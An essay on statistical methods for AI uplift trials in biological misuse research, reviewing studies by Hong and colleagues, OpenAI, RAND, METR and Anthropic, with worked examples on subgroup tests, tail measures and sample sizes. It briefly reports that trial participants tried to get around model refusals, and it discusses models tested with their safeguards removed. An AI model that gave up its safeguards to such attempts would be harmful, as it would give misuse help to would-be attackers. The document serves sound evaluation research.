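Hong and colleagues tested whether the AI's effect depended on four characteristics of the participants. They did this only for cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks. They specified these tests, except the one on YouTube searches, before they knew who had used AI.

Their measure is a ratio of odds ratios. In cell culture, AI multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8 overall. A ratio of 0.68 for biology experience means this factor was 32% smaller for each additional standard deviation of experience. If the factor was 1.8 for a participant with average experience, it would be about 1.2 for someone one standard deviation above average and 2.6 for someone one standard deviation below.

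| Characteristic | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) | P-value |
|---|---|---|
| Biology experience | 0.68 (0.34 to 1.36) | 0.27 |
| Experience with language models | 0.57 (0.28 to 1.16) | 0.12 |
| Nonverbal reasoning | 0.94 (0.39 to 2.27) | 0.90 |
| YouTube searches | 0.66 (0.27 to 1.65) | 0.38 |

Hong and colleagues conclude that they identified no subgroups with substantially different effects. That is true, but the intervals are so wide that large differences could easily have existed. Suppose that 55% of people at every level of experience would succeed without AI, and that AI multiplies the odds by 1.8 for a person of average experience. The interval for biology experience then allows all of the following:

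| Ratio of odds ratios | Success with AI, one standard deviation below average experience | Success with AI, one standard deviation above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34 (lower end) | 87% | 43% |
| 0.68 (estimate) | 76% | 60% |
| 1.36 (upper end) | 62% | 75% |

At the lower end of the interval, less experienced people gain 32 percentage points from AI and more experienced people lose 12. At the upper end, less experienced people gain seven points and more experienced people gain 20. The result is therefore consistent both with AI mainly helping beginners and with AI mainly helping experienced people. The trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting an interaction with biology experience only if the AI's odds ratio rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7 with each standard deviation of experience.

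The estimates weakly suggest that people with less experience of biology or of language models gained more. One would expect the opposite if skill with the models were the main limit, but the training before the trial may have reduced the differences in that skill.

The trial's participants also varied very little in biology experience. The trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. On a 30-point scale of biology experience, the average was below 5 in the internet-only group and exactly 5 in the AI group, and 84% of participants scored 10 or less. The test therefore compared complete beginners with people who had slightly more experience, so even a very precise result would not have shown how much a trained biologist gains from AI.

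The result for nonverbal reasoning shows why the interaction test matters. Each additional standard deviation of reasoning ability multiplied the odds of success by almost the same amount in both groups, 1.95 in the internet-only group and 1.84 in the AI group. But the relationship was statistically significant only in the internet-only group (p = 0.02, compared with p = 0.075 in the AI group), so comparing the p-values alone could make reasoning ability seem less important with AI.

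The timing of the measurements causes further problems. Participants completed the surveys in the fifth session, after they had begun working with or without AI, which could have changed how they described their experience from before the trial. Only 127 of the 153 participants took the reasoning test, which came at the end, so it leaves out many of those who gave up. YouTube searches, like attendance, came after random assignment, so AI could have affected them too.

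Comparisons by amount of AI use have the same problem. Within the AI group, neither the amount of text exchanged with the models nor the number of images uploaded predicted success. Hong and colleagues argue that this is evidence against a simple relationship in which more use leads to better results. But people chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked for more help. The interval for the amount of text also extends to an odds ratio of 2.73, so heavy users may have done considerably better.

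### OpenAI's 2024 study of experts and students

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) recruited people with much more varied expertise. Its results are now mainly of historical interest because it tested GPT-4, which is far behind current models. But it is still a useful example of how hard it is to compare experts with students.

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. Everyone had up to five hours to write answers to five tasks, which covered different stages of creating a biological threat. The experts who graded the answers did not know who had used GPT-4.

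| Measure (ten-point scale) | Experts' gain | Students' gain |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. The correction is debatable, since OpenAI says in a footnote that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant without it, and argues elsewhere that missing a real danger may be worse than a false alarm.

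The experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points, three and a half times the students' gain, but the difference of 0.63 points between the two gains was almost certainly not significant either. To be significant, it would need a standard error below about 0.32. If the two cohorts' results were equally precise, each cohort's gain would then have a standard error below 0.23, and the experts' gain would be nearly four standard errors from zero. A gain that far from zero should have stayed significant after the correction, but the experts' gain did not.

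Even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret, because the two cohorts used different versions of GPT-4. The experts had a research-only version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version, which often refused. According to OpenAI, about 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts', and students spent considerable time trying to get around the safeguards. The experts may have gained more because they knew more biology, because their model refused less often, or for both reasons, and the results do not show which.

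OpenAI chose this arrangement for security, because it did not want to give the unrestricted model to people it could not supervise in person. To separate the effects of expertise and model version, it could have randomly assigned the experts to the standard model, the unrestricted model, or the internet alone. The experts' gain from the standard model could then have been compared fairly with the students' gain. With 50 experts, however, each group would have had only about 17 people.

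The cohorts differed in other ways too. Around half the students used language models every day, while very few experts did. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25, so the company declined to draw strong conclusions from the comparison.

The scoring could also have favoured the experts. Anyone who missed a preliminary step received no points for more advanced steps in that part of the answer. Useful advice about a late step could therefore raise the score of an expert who already knew the basics, but not the score of a student who didn't. This may be realistic, because someone who failed at an earlier step couldn't use the advice in practice. But it means the students could have learned as much from the model as the experts did and still gained fewer points.

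### Kenyan entrepreneurs

Stronger evidence that an average can hide opposite effects comes from a field experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. Half received a business assistant based on GPT-4, which they could consult through WhatsApp. The rest received training guides from the International Labour Organization, according to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers teaches. The researchers then surveyed everyone's revenues and profits over about two and a half months.

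*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, found no significant average effect, but the result depended on how well the business had been doing before the experiment. The early working paper reported that high performers gained just over 15% and low performers lost about 8%. A later version reports a loss of nearly 10% for low performers and says more cautiously that high performers "may have benefited by over 15%". The two groups' effects differ by nearly a quarter of a standard deviation. The average effect is still not significant in the version published in *Management Science*.

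A study can fail to detect an average effect and still find a difference between subgroups. If the two subgroups were the same size, a gain of 15% in one and a loss of 10% in the other would average out to a gain of 2.5%. The interaction, which is the difference between the two effects, would be 25 percentage points. That is ten times the average effect, while its standard error would be only twice as large.

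The researchers also measured performance before the experiment, so the assistant could not have affected who counted as a high performer. Unusually strong businesses tend to do worse later and unusually weak ones tend to recover, but this happens with or without AI, so it cannot explain the result. However, the entrepreneurs reported their own revenues and profits, and an assistant that taught some of them to keep better accounts could have changed what they reported.

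High and low performers asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they followed different parts of it. According to Columbia Business School, weaker performers more often took generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising, which could cost money without solving the problem. Stronger performers tended to choose advice that suited their business. This supports the idea that AI can help people who can recognize bad advice and harm those who can't.

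Successful entrepreneurs may have gained more from the assistant for reasons other than business skill. They may also have more savings, better locations or more reliable customers, any of which could help them act on good advice. The experiment randomly assigned the assistant, but it could not randomly assign success. The reason hardly matters for predicting who will gain from the same assistant, but it matters a great deal for knowing whether training the weaker entrepreneurs would let them gain too.

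The finding that stronger performers gain more may not hold outside the study of shopkeepers. In the wet-laboratory trial, the estimates leaned towards larger gains for people with less experience. Participants in that trial could try again after following bad advice, whereas a shopkeeper would lose money. Researchers who study biological misuse will need evidence from biology to say which subgroup gains most.

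### Software developers who would not work without AI

Subgroup comparisons include only people who take part, and those who gain most from AI may refuse. METR ran into this problem when it studied experienced open-source software developers. In its first trial, between February and June 2025, 16 developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

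METR started a second study in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports these estimates:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

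The returning developers seem to have gained more than the new ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance, with a p-value of about 0.3. The change from the original trial to the returning developers' late-2025 result is larger, with a p-value of about 0.02, assuming the estimates are independent. Neither of the late-2025 estimates is significant on its own.

METR nevertheless considers the new data only very weak evidence about how much AI speeds developers up. More developers were declining to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR did not allow AI. METR had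 also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

A study can miss a large gain if developers leave out the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has 90 tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and ten that each take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. AI cuts the total from 380 hours to 200, a reduction of 47%. If the developer submits only the 90 ordinary tasks, the study will find no effect, and no analysis of those tasks can reveal the gain on the other ten.

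METR believes that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that its estimate is probably a lower limit on the true gain. This seems right, because most of the selection effects METR describes would make the measured gain too small. The size of the missing gain is still unknown, and developers' own accounts can't be used to measure it, since METR's first trial showed they can be quite unreliable.

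As people get used to working with AI, trials of biological misuse could develop the same problem. If skilled users refuse to join a trial because it has an internet-only group, they will be missing from its subgroup comparisons too.

In METR's approach, each developer does several tasks with AI and several without it, so researchers can estimate an effect for each person. They can't do this in a trial where each person works under only one condition. But METR's original trial had only 246 tasks, or about 15 per developer. Scaling the precision of the overall result to 15 tasks gives a 95% interval for one developer that runs from roughly half to almost double the estimate. That might be enough to identify someone who works five times as fast with AI, but not someone who works 30% faster.

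### When causal forests help

Ordinary subgroup tests require researchers to choose in advance which characteristics to test, but a causal forest, a machine-learning method, searches for relevant characteristics in the data. It consists of many decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits the participants by characteristics measured before the study. Each split uses the characteristic and cutoff that best separate people with larger effects from people with smaller ones. The forest combines the trees' results to predict the AI's average effect on people with a given set of characteristics.

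A search like this could easily find subgroups whose effects differ only by chance. To prevent this, each tree normally uses one part of its data to choose the splits and a separate part to estimate the effects. A split that arose only by chance in the first part should show little or no difference in the second.

Causal forests are most useful when a study has thousands of participants and many baseline measurements, and the researchers have no strong theory about who will gain. For example, AI might mainly help people who have some laboratory training, use chatbots often and have never done the task before. Researchers might not think to test that combination, and testing each characteristic separately could miss it.

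The method needs many participants because every split leaves fewer people to compare. Suppose a tree uses half of the wet-laboratory trial's 153 participants to choose its splits and the other half to estimate effects. Three rounds of splitting would produce eight subgroups of about ten people, five with AI and five without. If about half of the people in a subgroup succeeded, the 95% interval for the AI's effect there would extend about 62 percentage points on either side of the estimate. With the 640 people in the Kenyan experiment, it would extend about 31 points, and with 8,000 people, about 9.

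Combining many trees makes the predictions more stable, but all the trees use the same participants, so adding trees doesn't make up for a small sample. A causal forest with 150 people will often predict nearly the same effect for everyone, but this is not evidence that everyone gained equally. For a trial of that size, testing one or two interactions chosen in advance is a better use of the data.

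When a study is large enough for a causal forest, the researchers should check the forest's predictions on participants whose data were not used to fit it. They can rank these people by predicted gain and compare the AI's actual effect in the top fifth with its effect in the rest. If the top fifth gain no more than the others, the forest has not found a useful pattern. Each prediction is still an average over people with similar baseline measurements, so a forest cannot identify a minority whose measurements look like everybody else's. If the five people in the hypothetical trial gained because they were unusually persistent, and nobody had measured persistence, the forest could not pick them out, even in a very large trial.

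## Measuring the strongest performers

If researchers didn't measure persistence before a study, they can't compare persistent people with everyone else. They can still compare the best results in the group with AI to the best results in the group without it. A tail estimand is any quantity that describes those best results, and researchers can estimate one without knowing in advance who will gain.

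### Four measures of the best results

This table gives the true values of four tail estimands for the hypothetical trial, in which AI adds 4 points for five people in every 100. Researchers would see these values only in an enormous trial.

| Measure | Internet only | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, for comparison | 10.0 | 10.2 | 0.2 |
| 95th percentile | 13.3 | 13.9 | 0.6 |
| Share scoring above 14 | 2.3% | 4.7% | 2.4 percentage points |
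| Mean of the top 5% | 14.1 | 15.1 | 1.0 |
| Expected best of 20 people | 13.7 | 14.6 | 0.9 |

A quantile effect is the difference between the two groups' scores at a chosen percentile. At the 95th percentile, for example, it compares the scores that 95% of each group do not exceed. It suits a threat model in which the likely attacker's ability is roughly known, such as someone who would just make the top 5% of science graduates. It doesn't depend on how far the best scores exceed the chosen percentile, so one plan's extreme score cannot change the result.

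The difference in the share of people scoring above a threshold suits a threat model in which a plan either works or fails and many people might each try once. Multiplying this difference by the number of attackers gives the number of extra successes, so it is the right measure for calculating expected harm. Using it requires knowing the score a plan needs to work. If a plan needs 16 points, a rise in the share above 14 may only mean that more people fail by a smaller margin.

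The mean of the top 5% or 10% of scores depends on how high the best scores are as well as how many there are. Unlike a percentile, it rises if the best person's score improves from 16 to 20. It suits the case of a well-funded programme that can choose its staff from the most able people available, if better work by those people would do more damage.

The expected best of n attempts fits a group that has many members, or makes many attempts, and needs only one good plan. If F(y) is the share of people who score y or less, the chance that all n attempts score y or less is F(y)ⁿ. To estimate the expected best from a trial with N people in a group, researchers take every possible set of n people, note the best score in each set and average those scores. They don't have to list the sets, because the person ranked i from the bottom has the best score in a known share of them:

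C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a group of a. The estimate is the sum of all the scores, each multiplied by its share. It works best when n is much smaller than N. If n equals N, there is only one possible set, and the estimate is the top score in the group.

### Whose gain a quantile effect measures

A quantile effect can be read as the gain of the person at that rank only under rank invariance, the assumption that AI leaves everybody's rank unchanged. Six invented scores show how misleading that assumption can be:

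| Person | Without AI | With AI | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Cara | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Ana gained 7 points with AI and overtook the other two, who gained nothing. Sorted from lowest to highest, the scores are 2, 5 and 8 without AI and 5, 8 and 9 with it, so the quantile effects are 3 at the bottom, 3 in the middle and 1 at the top. Someone who read these effects as personal gains would wrongly conclude that everyone gained a little and that the strongest person gained least.

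The quantile effect of 1 at the top still correctly measures how much better the best result is when people have AI. If the worry is that somebody will produce a workable plan, it doesn't matter whether that person is Ana or Cara. But the person's identity matters a great deal for deciding whose access to restrict, and the quantile effects don't show that the danger comes from the person who was weakest without AI.

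Researchers can partly check whether ranks changed by comparing the backgrounds of the top tenth in the AI and internet-only groups. If ranks didn't change, the two mixes should be about the same. In a large trial, if 60% of the internet-only group's top tenth had doctorates but only 20% of the AI group's did, that would be good evidence that less qualified people had overtaken more qualified ones. Similar mixes would be much weaker evidence that ranks stayed the same, since people with the same background can trade places.

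Even without any assumption about ranks, a truly positive effect at any quantile means that somebody gained. If nobody had gained, the group's score could not be higher at any rank.

### A welfare reform with winners and losers

The average effect in one policy experiment missed differences of this kind. Bitler, Gelbach and Hoynes (2006), in *What Mean Impacts Miss*, studied Jobs First, a welfare programme in Connecticut. The state had randomly assigned about half of 4,803 welfare cases to the new programme and the rest to the old one. Jobs First let people keep their full benefits while earning up to the poverty line, but normally stopped the benefits after 21 months.

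After the time limit began to take effect, Jobs First raised average income by $14 a quarter, with a standard error of $78, which is a null average effect. The quantile effects were zero for the lowest 18 percentiles, where people had no recorded income under either programme. They were negative for the next 24 percentiles, by as much as $300 a quarter, and mostly positive in the upper half, by up to $300. Economic theory had predicted roughly this pattern, because some people would earn enough to make up for their lost benefits and others would not.

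Looking at 97 percentiles creates many chances for a false positive, so Bitler and colleagues also tested whole ranges of percentiles. For the range with losses, the p-value was 0.075 when they tested all the percentiles together and 0.022 when they tested the largest loss. They conclude that there were "definitely" negative effects on some women, which is a little strong for those p-values, although the theory supports their conclusion. They cannot identify the women who lost income, because some women may have changed rank.

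Comparing subgroup averages would have missed the pattern, because the quantile effects varied much more within the usual subgroups than the average effects varied between them. In a follow-up, Bitler, Gelbach and Hoynes simulated earnings as if everyone in a subgroup had gained the same amount, and the simulation matched the actual quantile effects poorly. An uplift study could likewise find similar average effects for experts and students even if the effects differed greatly among the experts.

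The experiment also shows the limits of the method. Bitler and colleagues had more than 30,000 quarterly observations in each of the two periods they studied, but still left the 98th and 99th percentiles out of their graphs because the estimates were too noisy. Those percentiles would be among the most interesting in a study of misuse.

### The price in precision

Estimates at the top are noisy because few people score there. In a group of n people, the standard error of a percentile is approximately

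√(q(1 − q)/n) / f

where q is 0.95 for the 95th percentile and f is the share of people per point of score near that percentile. In the hypothetical trial's internet-only group, about 5.2% of people fall within each point near the 95th percentile, so the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05/100)/0.052, or about 0.42. It is about 0.57 in the AI group, where the scores near the top are spread more thinly. The standard error of the difference is therefore √(0.42² + 0.57²), or about 0.7.

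The quantile effect of 0.6 is three times the average effect of 0.2, but its standard error is more than twice as large. Even if the estimates exactly matched the true values, neither effect would be statistically significant. The 95% interval for the quantile effect would run from about −0.8 to 2.0.

| Measure | True difference | Standard error, 100 per group | Chance of detection | People needed per group for an 80% chance |
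|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.2 | 0.3 | 10% | 1,700 |
| 95th percentile | 0.6 | 0.7 | 14% | 1,050 |
| Share above 14 | 2.4 percentage points | 2.6 percentage points | 6% | 1,000 |
| Mean of the top 5% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 20% | 600 |
| Expected best of 20 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 20% | 600 |

These figures are approximate, and the row for the share above 14 assumes an exact test, which such small counts require. The mean of the top 5% and the expected best of 20 do best here because they reflect how much the responders' scores rise. Even with these measures, a trial with 100 people per group would miss the gain four times out of five.

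Tail measures need much larger samples than the mean when the gain is not concentrated at the top. If AI raised everyone's score by 0.2 points, a trial would need about 1,600 people per group to detect the change in the mean and about 7,000 to detect the same change in the 95th percentile. Researchers who are unsure which pattern to expect should report both the mean and a tail measure, and decide beforehand which is the main result.

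### Ceilings, lucky grades and late thresholds

A tail measure cannot detect gains above the test's maximum score. If the test in the hypothetical trial had a maximum of 13, the 95th percentile and the mean of the top 5% would both be 13 in each group, so neither measure would show an effect. The gain at the top would appear only in the share of people who reached the maximum, which would be 9.8% with AI and 6.7% without. Researchers should check how many people reached the maximum before they interpret a small tail effect.

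Grading errors also matter more at the top, because the plan with the highest mark is often one that a grader marked too generously. Suppose the true quality of plans has a standard deviation of 2 points and grading errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest mark among 100 plans will then be about 1.1 points too high, on average. This happens in both groups, so it distorts the comparison between them less than it distorts a judgment of whether the best plan would work. To check for this error, new graders who don't know the first marks can regrade the top few plans.

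Another danger is choosing the threshold after seeing the scores. Suppose AI has no effect in a trial with 100 people per group. If the researchers try every cutoff between the median and the 95th percentile and report the most favourable one, they have roughly a 30% chance of finding a significant difference, instead of 5%. They can best avoid this by taking the threshold from the threat model before the trial. If they have already searched, they can shuffle the group labels many times, repeat the whole search each time, and see how often chance produces a difference as large as the one they found.

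The choice of measure raises the same problem. Anthropic tests its models by having them predict how well RNA sequences will perform and then design better ones. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 (the document a company publishes about a model's tests), it explains that two newer measures, accuracy on the best 5% of the sequences and the median quality of the designs, separate its recent models more clearly. The company learned this from results, so it was right to leave its pass marks on the older measures.

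The new measures did show a gain that the old average had hidden. When Anthropic let models study eight earlier attempts, their accuracy over all the sequences barely changed or got worse, but their accuracy on the best sequences improved. The models were working alone, so this result doesn't measure human uplift.

### Comparing the best of 12 with the best of six

The larger of two groups will usually contain the best result, even if AI has no effect. With 12 people in one group and six in the other, the best result will be in the larger group two times out of three by chance alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 will also be about 0.36 standard deviations higher, on average, than the best of six.

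The solution is to compare the best scores from the same number of people in each group. If one group has 12 people and the other has six, the larger group contains 924 possible sets of six. The average of the best scores in those sets is comparable with the best score in the smaller group. For example, if the best of the 12 protocols has two serious mistakes and several others have four, the average for the larger group is about three, because half of the sets leave out the best protocol.

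These group sizes come from a trial reported in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published in April 2026. Biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recreating a virus. Six had only the internet, ten had the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6, and 12 had Mythos Preview without its usual safeguards. Mythos Preview also did the task by itself five times. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail.

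| Author of the protocol | Number of protocols | Mean critical failures | Fewest critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologist with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 | 2 |
| Biologist with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 | 2 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 | 3 |

The mean and the best result lead to different conclusions here. Biologists with Mythos Preview did much better on average than those with Opus 4.6, but the best protocols in the two groups had the same number of failures. The model alone had a slightly better average than the biologists who used it, but one of the biologists beat all five of its attempts. That could easily be luck. With 12 biologists and only five solo attempts, a biologist would have had the best protocol about 70% of the time even if the two groups were equally good.

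Anthropic had decided to consider the result notable if people with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures. They averaged 4.3, far above that threshold, but the average alone could not have ruled out a dangerous protocol. One biologist with no failures and 11 with an average of 4.7 would have produced the same result. The best protocol still had two failures, which is better evidence that nobody succeeded.

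### Trials that judged the best plan

RAND, an American research organisation, published the earliest of these planning trials, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, in 2024. Participants planned an attack using either the internet alone or the internet and one of two language models. Plans made with one model scored slightly lower than those made without AI, and plans made with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was significant. The models refused some requests, so the averages may understate how much they could help participants who knew how to get around refusals. The study used models from 2023, so its result can't be applied to current ones.

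Anthropic's planning trials in 2025 had a similar design but removed the model's safeguards. Anthropic reported that people with Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, as a group scored much higher than the internet-only group and made substantially fewer critical mistakes. In March 2025, before releasing those models, the company had reported that even the highest-scoring plan from an earlier trial contained mistakes that would have made it fail. These results are compatible because a much better plan can still fail.

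A second trial in the Mythos Preview system card used the best plan as its main criterion. Ten biologists with PhD-level training had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological scenario with the model. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the model had substantially improved even one plan, that plan was credible enough to carry out, and the results stood out from those of earlier models. No plan met this standard, and experts found technical gaps in even the best ones.

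This criterion can detect a gain that a comparison of means would hide, but with only ten participants it would often miss one. If 5% of such biologists could produce a qualifying plan, a group of ten would include none of them 60% of the time. Zero successes out of ten would rule out only success rates above 26%, with 95% confidence.

The graders also had to judge how much the model had improved each plan without seeing what the same person would have written alone. Nobody can observe such individual effects directly. Some experts can devise a credible plan without any help, so a good plan does not by itself demonstrate uplift. An internet-only group would have helped, because the researchers could then have compared the best plans written with and without AI.

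Anthropic also asked more than a dozen experts to test Mythos Preview and rate its help from 0 to 4. A median rating of 2 or more would be a meaningful sign that the model had reached the threshold for known weapons. For novel weapons, at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, had to give it a 4, meaning rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The median was 2 and nobody gave a 4. It is sensible to count the top ratings for the more dangerous case, but a third is a lot to require. If the model gave world-class help to one expert in ten, a panel of this size would almost never reach that share.

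### Later trials with teams

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 by giving the scenario-planning task to five teams of three non-specialists. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but every plan had at least one critical gap.

The same system card describes a harmless exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, designed strategies to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams did better than all the specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, and called it the strongest evidence from any single test that the model was near the threshold for novel weapons.

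That evidence is weak because there were only six teams. If specialists and generalists were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. Everyone also had AI, so the exercise did not measure how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools, compared with 16 hours in the exercise, but nobody tested that estimate.

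Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1, with two specialist teams and three generalist teams. It reported in September 2026 that the specialists scored marginally higher overall this time, although the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. It also noted that the strongest generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. That compares the best of three teams with what may have been the worse of two. If all the teams were equally good, the best generalist team on any single measure would beat at least one specialist team 90% of the time. Winning on every measure is less likely, but scores on the measures are probably correlated. The graders' inability to reliably distinguish the plans is more useful evidence than the strongest generalist team's result.

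### From a few dozen plans to thousands

Biologists and teams with Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 produced 27 plans in the three trials of dangerous tasks, and none was free of critical problems. The tasks and models differed, so the combined result is only a rough guide. If these had been 27 independent attempts at one task, the result would rule out a success rate above about 10%. But a success rate of one in 1,000 would produce no successes in 27 attempts 97% of the time. To rule out that rate, researchers would need about 3,000 plans without a success, because 3,000 attempts at that rate would have a 95% chance of producing at least one.

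Extrapolating from the scores instead requires an assumption about the shape of the tail. This table shows how far above the mean the best plan would be, in standard deviations, for three possible shapes:

| Number of plans | Scores spread evenly up to a fixed limit | Bell curve | Exponential, with a long upper tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
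| 10,000 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 8.8 |

A small trial reveals little about how good the best of thousands of plans would be, because thirty scores can't reliably distinguish a bell curve from one with a somewhat longer tail. If the tail is long, the best of 1,000 plans is far better than any a small trial would find. If some obstacle stops everyone at about the same point, thousands of extra plans add almost nothing.

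The best of thousands of plans is probably less alarming than these figures suggest. Few people have both a biologist's training and the intent to attack, so thousands of plans would more plausibly come from a few people running a model repeatedly, and those plans would resemble one another. All five teams in the Mythos 5 trial chose the same class of agent, and expert and generalist users of Mythos 5.1 found that it kept returning to the same design whatever they asked. If quality follows a bell curve and half of its variation comes from choices that the model makes the same way every time, the best of 1,000 plans averages 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, down from 3.2.

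An attacker also has to recognise the best plan. In a trial, experts identify it, but an attacker who lacks their knowledge must guess or test the plans in a laboratory. Suppose the attacker's ratings of the plans correlate at 0.3 with their true quality. On average, the plan the attacker rates highest out of 1,000 will then be only about 1.0 standard deviation above the mean, which is worse than what someone with perfect judgement would get by choosing from ten.

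Mythos Preview offered limited help with this choice. Graders found that it sometimes elaborated on unworkable ideas without challenging them, and Anthropic concluded that it could not yet tell workable approaches from unworkable ones well enough to replace an expert. Anthropic observed that Mythos 5.1 users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. A model much better at judging plans could therefore make large numbers of attempts more dangerous, even if the average plan it helped people write did not improve.

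## Designing a study that can find gains in a minority

Rank tests, subgroup comparisons and tail measures work better when a study includes many people the AI can help. Researchers can control this most when they choose participants.

### Recruiting people who might gain

Suppose that 10% of people succeed at a task without AI. The AI raises the chance of success by 40 percentage points for responders and does nothing for anyone else. This table shows how many people a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting the average effect, with a two-sided test at the 5% level:

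| Responders' share of the sample | Success rate with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 1,030 |
| 20% | 18% | 290 |
| 25% | 20% | 200 |
| 50% | 30% | 62 |

Raising the responders' share from a tenth to a half cuts the required sample by a factor of about 17.

The main difficulty is predicting who will respond. If a tenth of applicants are responders, a screening test must accept them at nine times the rate of other people to make them half of the sample. A test that accepted 90% of responders and 10% of everyone else would do this, and researchers would have to screen about 690 applicants to fill the 124 places. Few tests are that accurate, but one that accepted 60% of responders and 20% of everyone else would still make responders a quarter of the sample and cut the study to about a fifth of its original size. Researchers would have to screen about 1,660 applicants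 for that study.

A threat model may suggest what predicts a gain from AI, such as some training in the step where people usually get stuck. Researchers could also give applicants two short problems, one with AI and one without, and prefer those who do better with AI. Testing applicants only with AI would let in many who would do just as well unaided. Researchers will misclassify some applicants with any such test, but errors made before random assignment dilute the sample without biasing the comparison between the groups.

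Small studies can help researchers find a predictor of who benefits from AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that directly observing people working with AI is useful for more than testing hypotheses. Ten people are far too few to estimate an average effect, but watching them could show which steps the AI helps with and what traits are shared by the people who benefit.

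Selective recruitment also limits the result to the people admitted to the study. With the better of the two tests, 18% of applicants get in and gain 20 points on average. That adds only 3.6 points to the average for all applicants, and the study doesn't measure the effect on the other 82%. Researchers should report the share of applicants who passed the screening along with the gain.

Some researchers already set both a minimum and a maximum level of expertise for participants. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon-led study of whether a model helps non-specialists plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Participants in the biology part needed at least one college-level course in a subject such as microbiology, but could not have completed a life sciences degree.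 Limits like these exclude people who know too little to use the advice and people who may not need it. But they are crude, because two students who took the same course may gain very different amounts.

### Assigning people to groups

Random assignment balances the groups on average, but a small subgroup can still be split unevenly between them. If a study includes ten experts and assigns each by coin toss, at least eight of them will land in the same group about 11% of the time. With an eight-to-two split, the standard error of the estimated gain for experts is 25% larger than with an even split.

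Stratified assignment prevents this. Researchers sort participants by a characteristic such as experience, then randomly give the AI to half of the people at each level. In the 2025 wet-laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues sorted people only by whether they came in the morning or the afternoon, to make sure there was enough laboratory space. This did not guarantee that the groups with and without the AI would have similar education or experience, although Hong and colleagues report that the groups were well balanced on the characteristics they measured.

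Stratification also makes the estimate of the average effect more precise if the characteristic predicts the outcome. If a pre-test correlates at 0.7 with the final score, using it in both assignment and analysis cuts the number of people needed by about half. Researchers should stratify by only one or two characteristics, because using many leaves too few people in each group to split between treatment and control.

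When participants can share answers, assigning whole teams or classes may be better than assigning individuals. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends matching the unit of assignment to the way participants affect one another. This design needs more participants, because 100 people in teams of five provide only 20 units to compare.

### Having each expert work with and without the AI

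Experts vary more than novices do. Someone three years past a doctorate and someone who has run a laboratory for 20 years are both experts, but they may perform very differently without AI. After the 2025 trial, one critic proposed a crossover design to deal with this, in which each expert does one task with the AI and a matched task without it. Half of the experts start with the AI and half without it.

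Comparing people with themselves removes differences in general ability. The saving depends on how closely a person's unaided scores on the two tasks are correlated. These are the numbers needed for an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of half a standard deviation:

| Design | Experts needed in total |
|---|---|
| Two separate groups | 128 |
| Crossover, correlation of 0.5 | 34 |
| Crossover, correlation of 0.8 | 15 |

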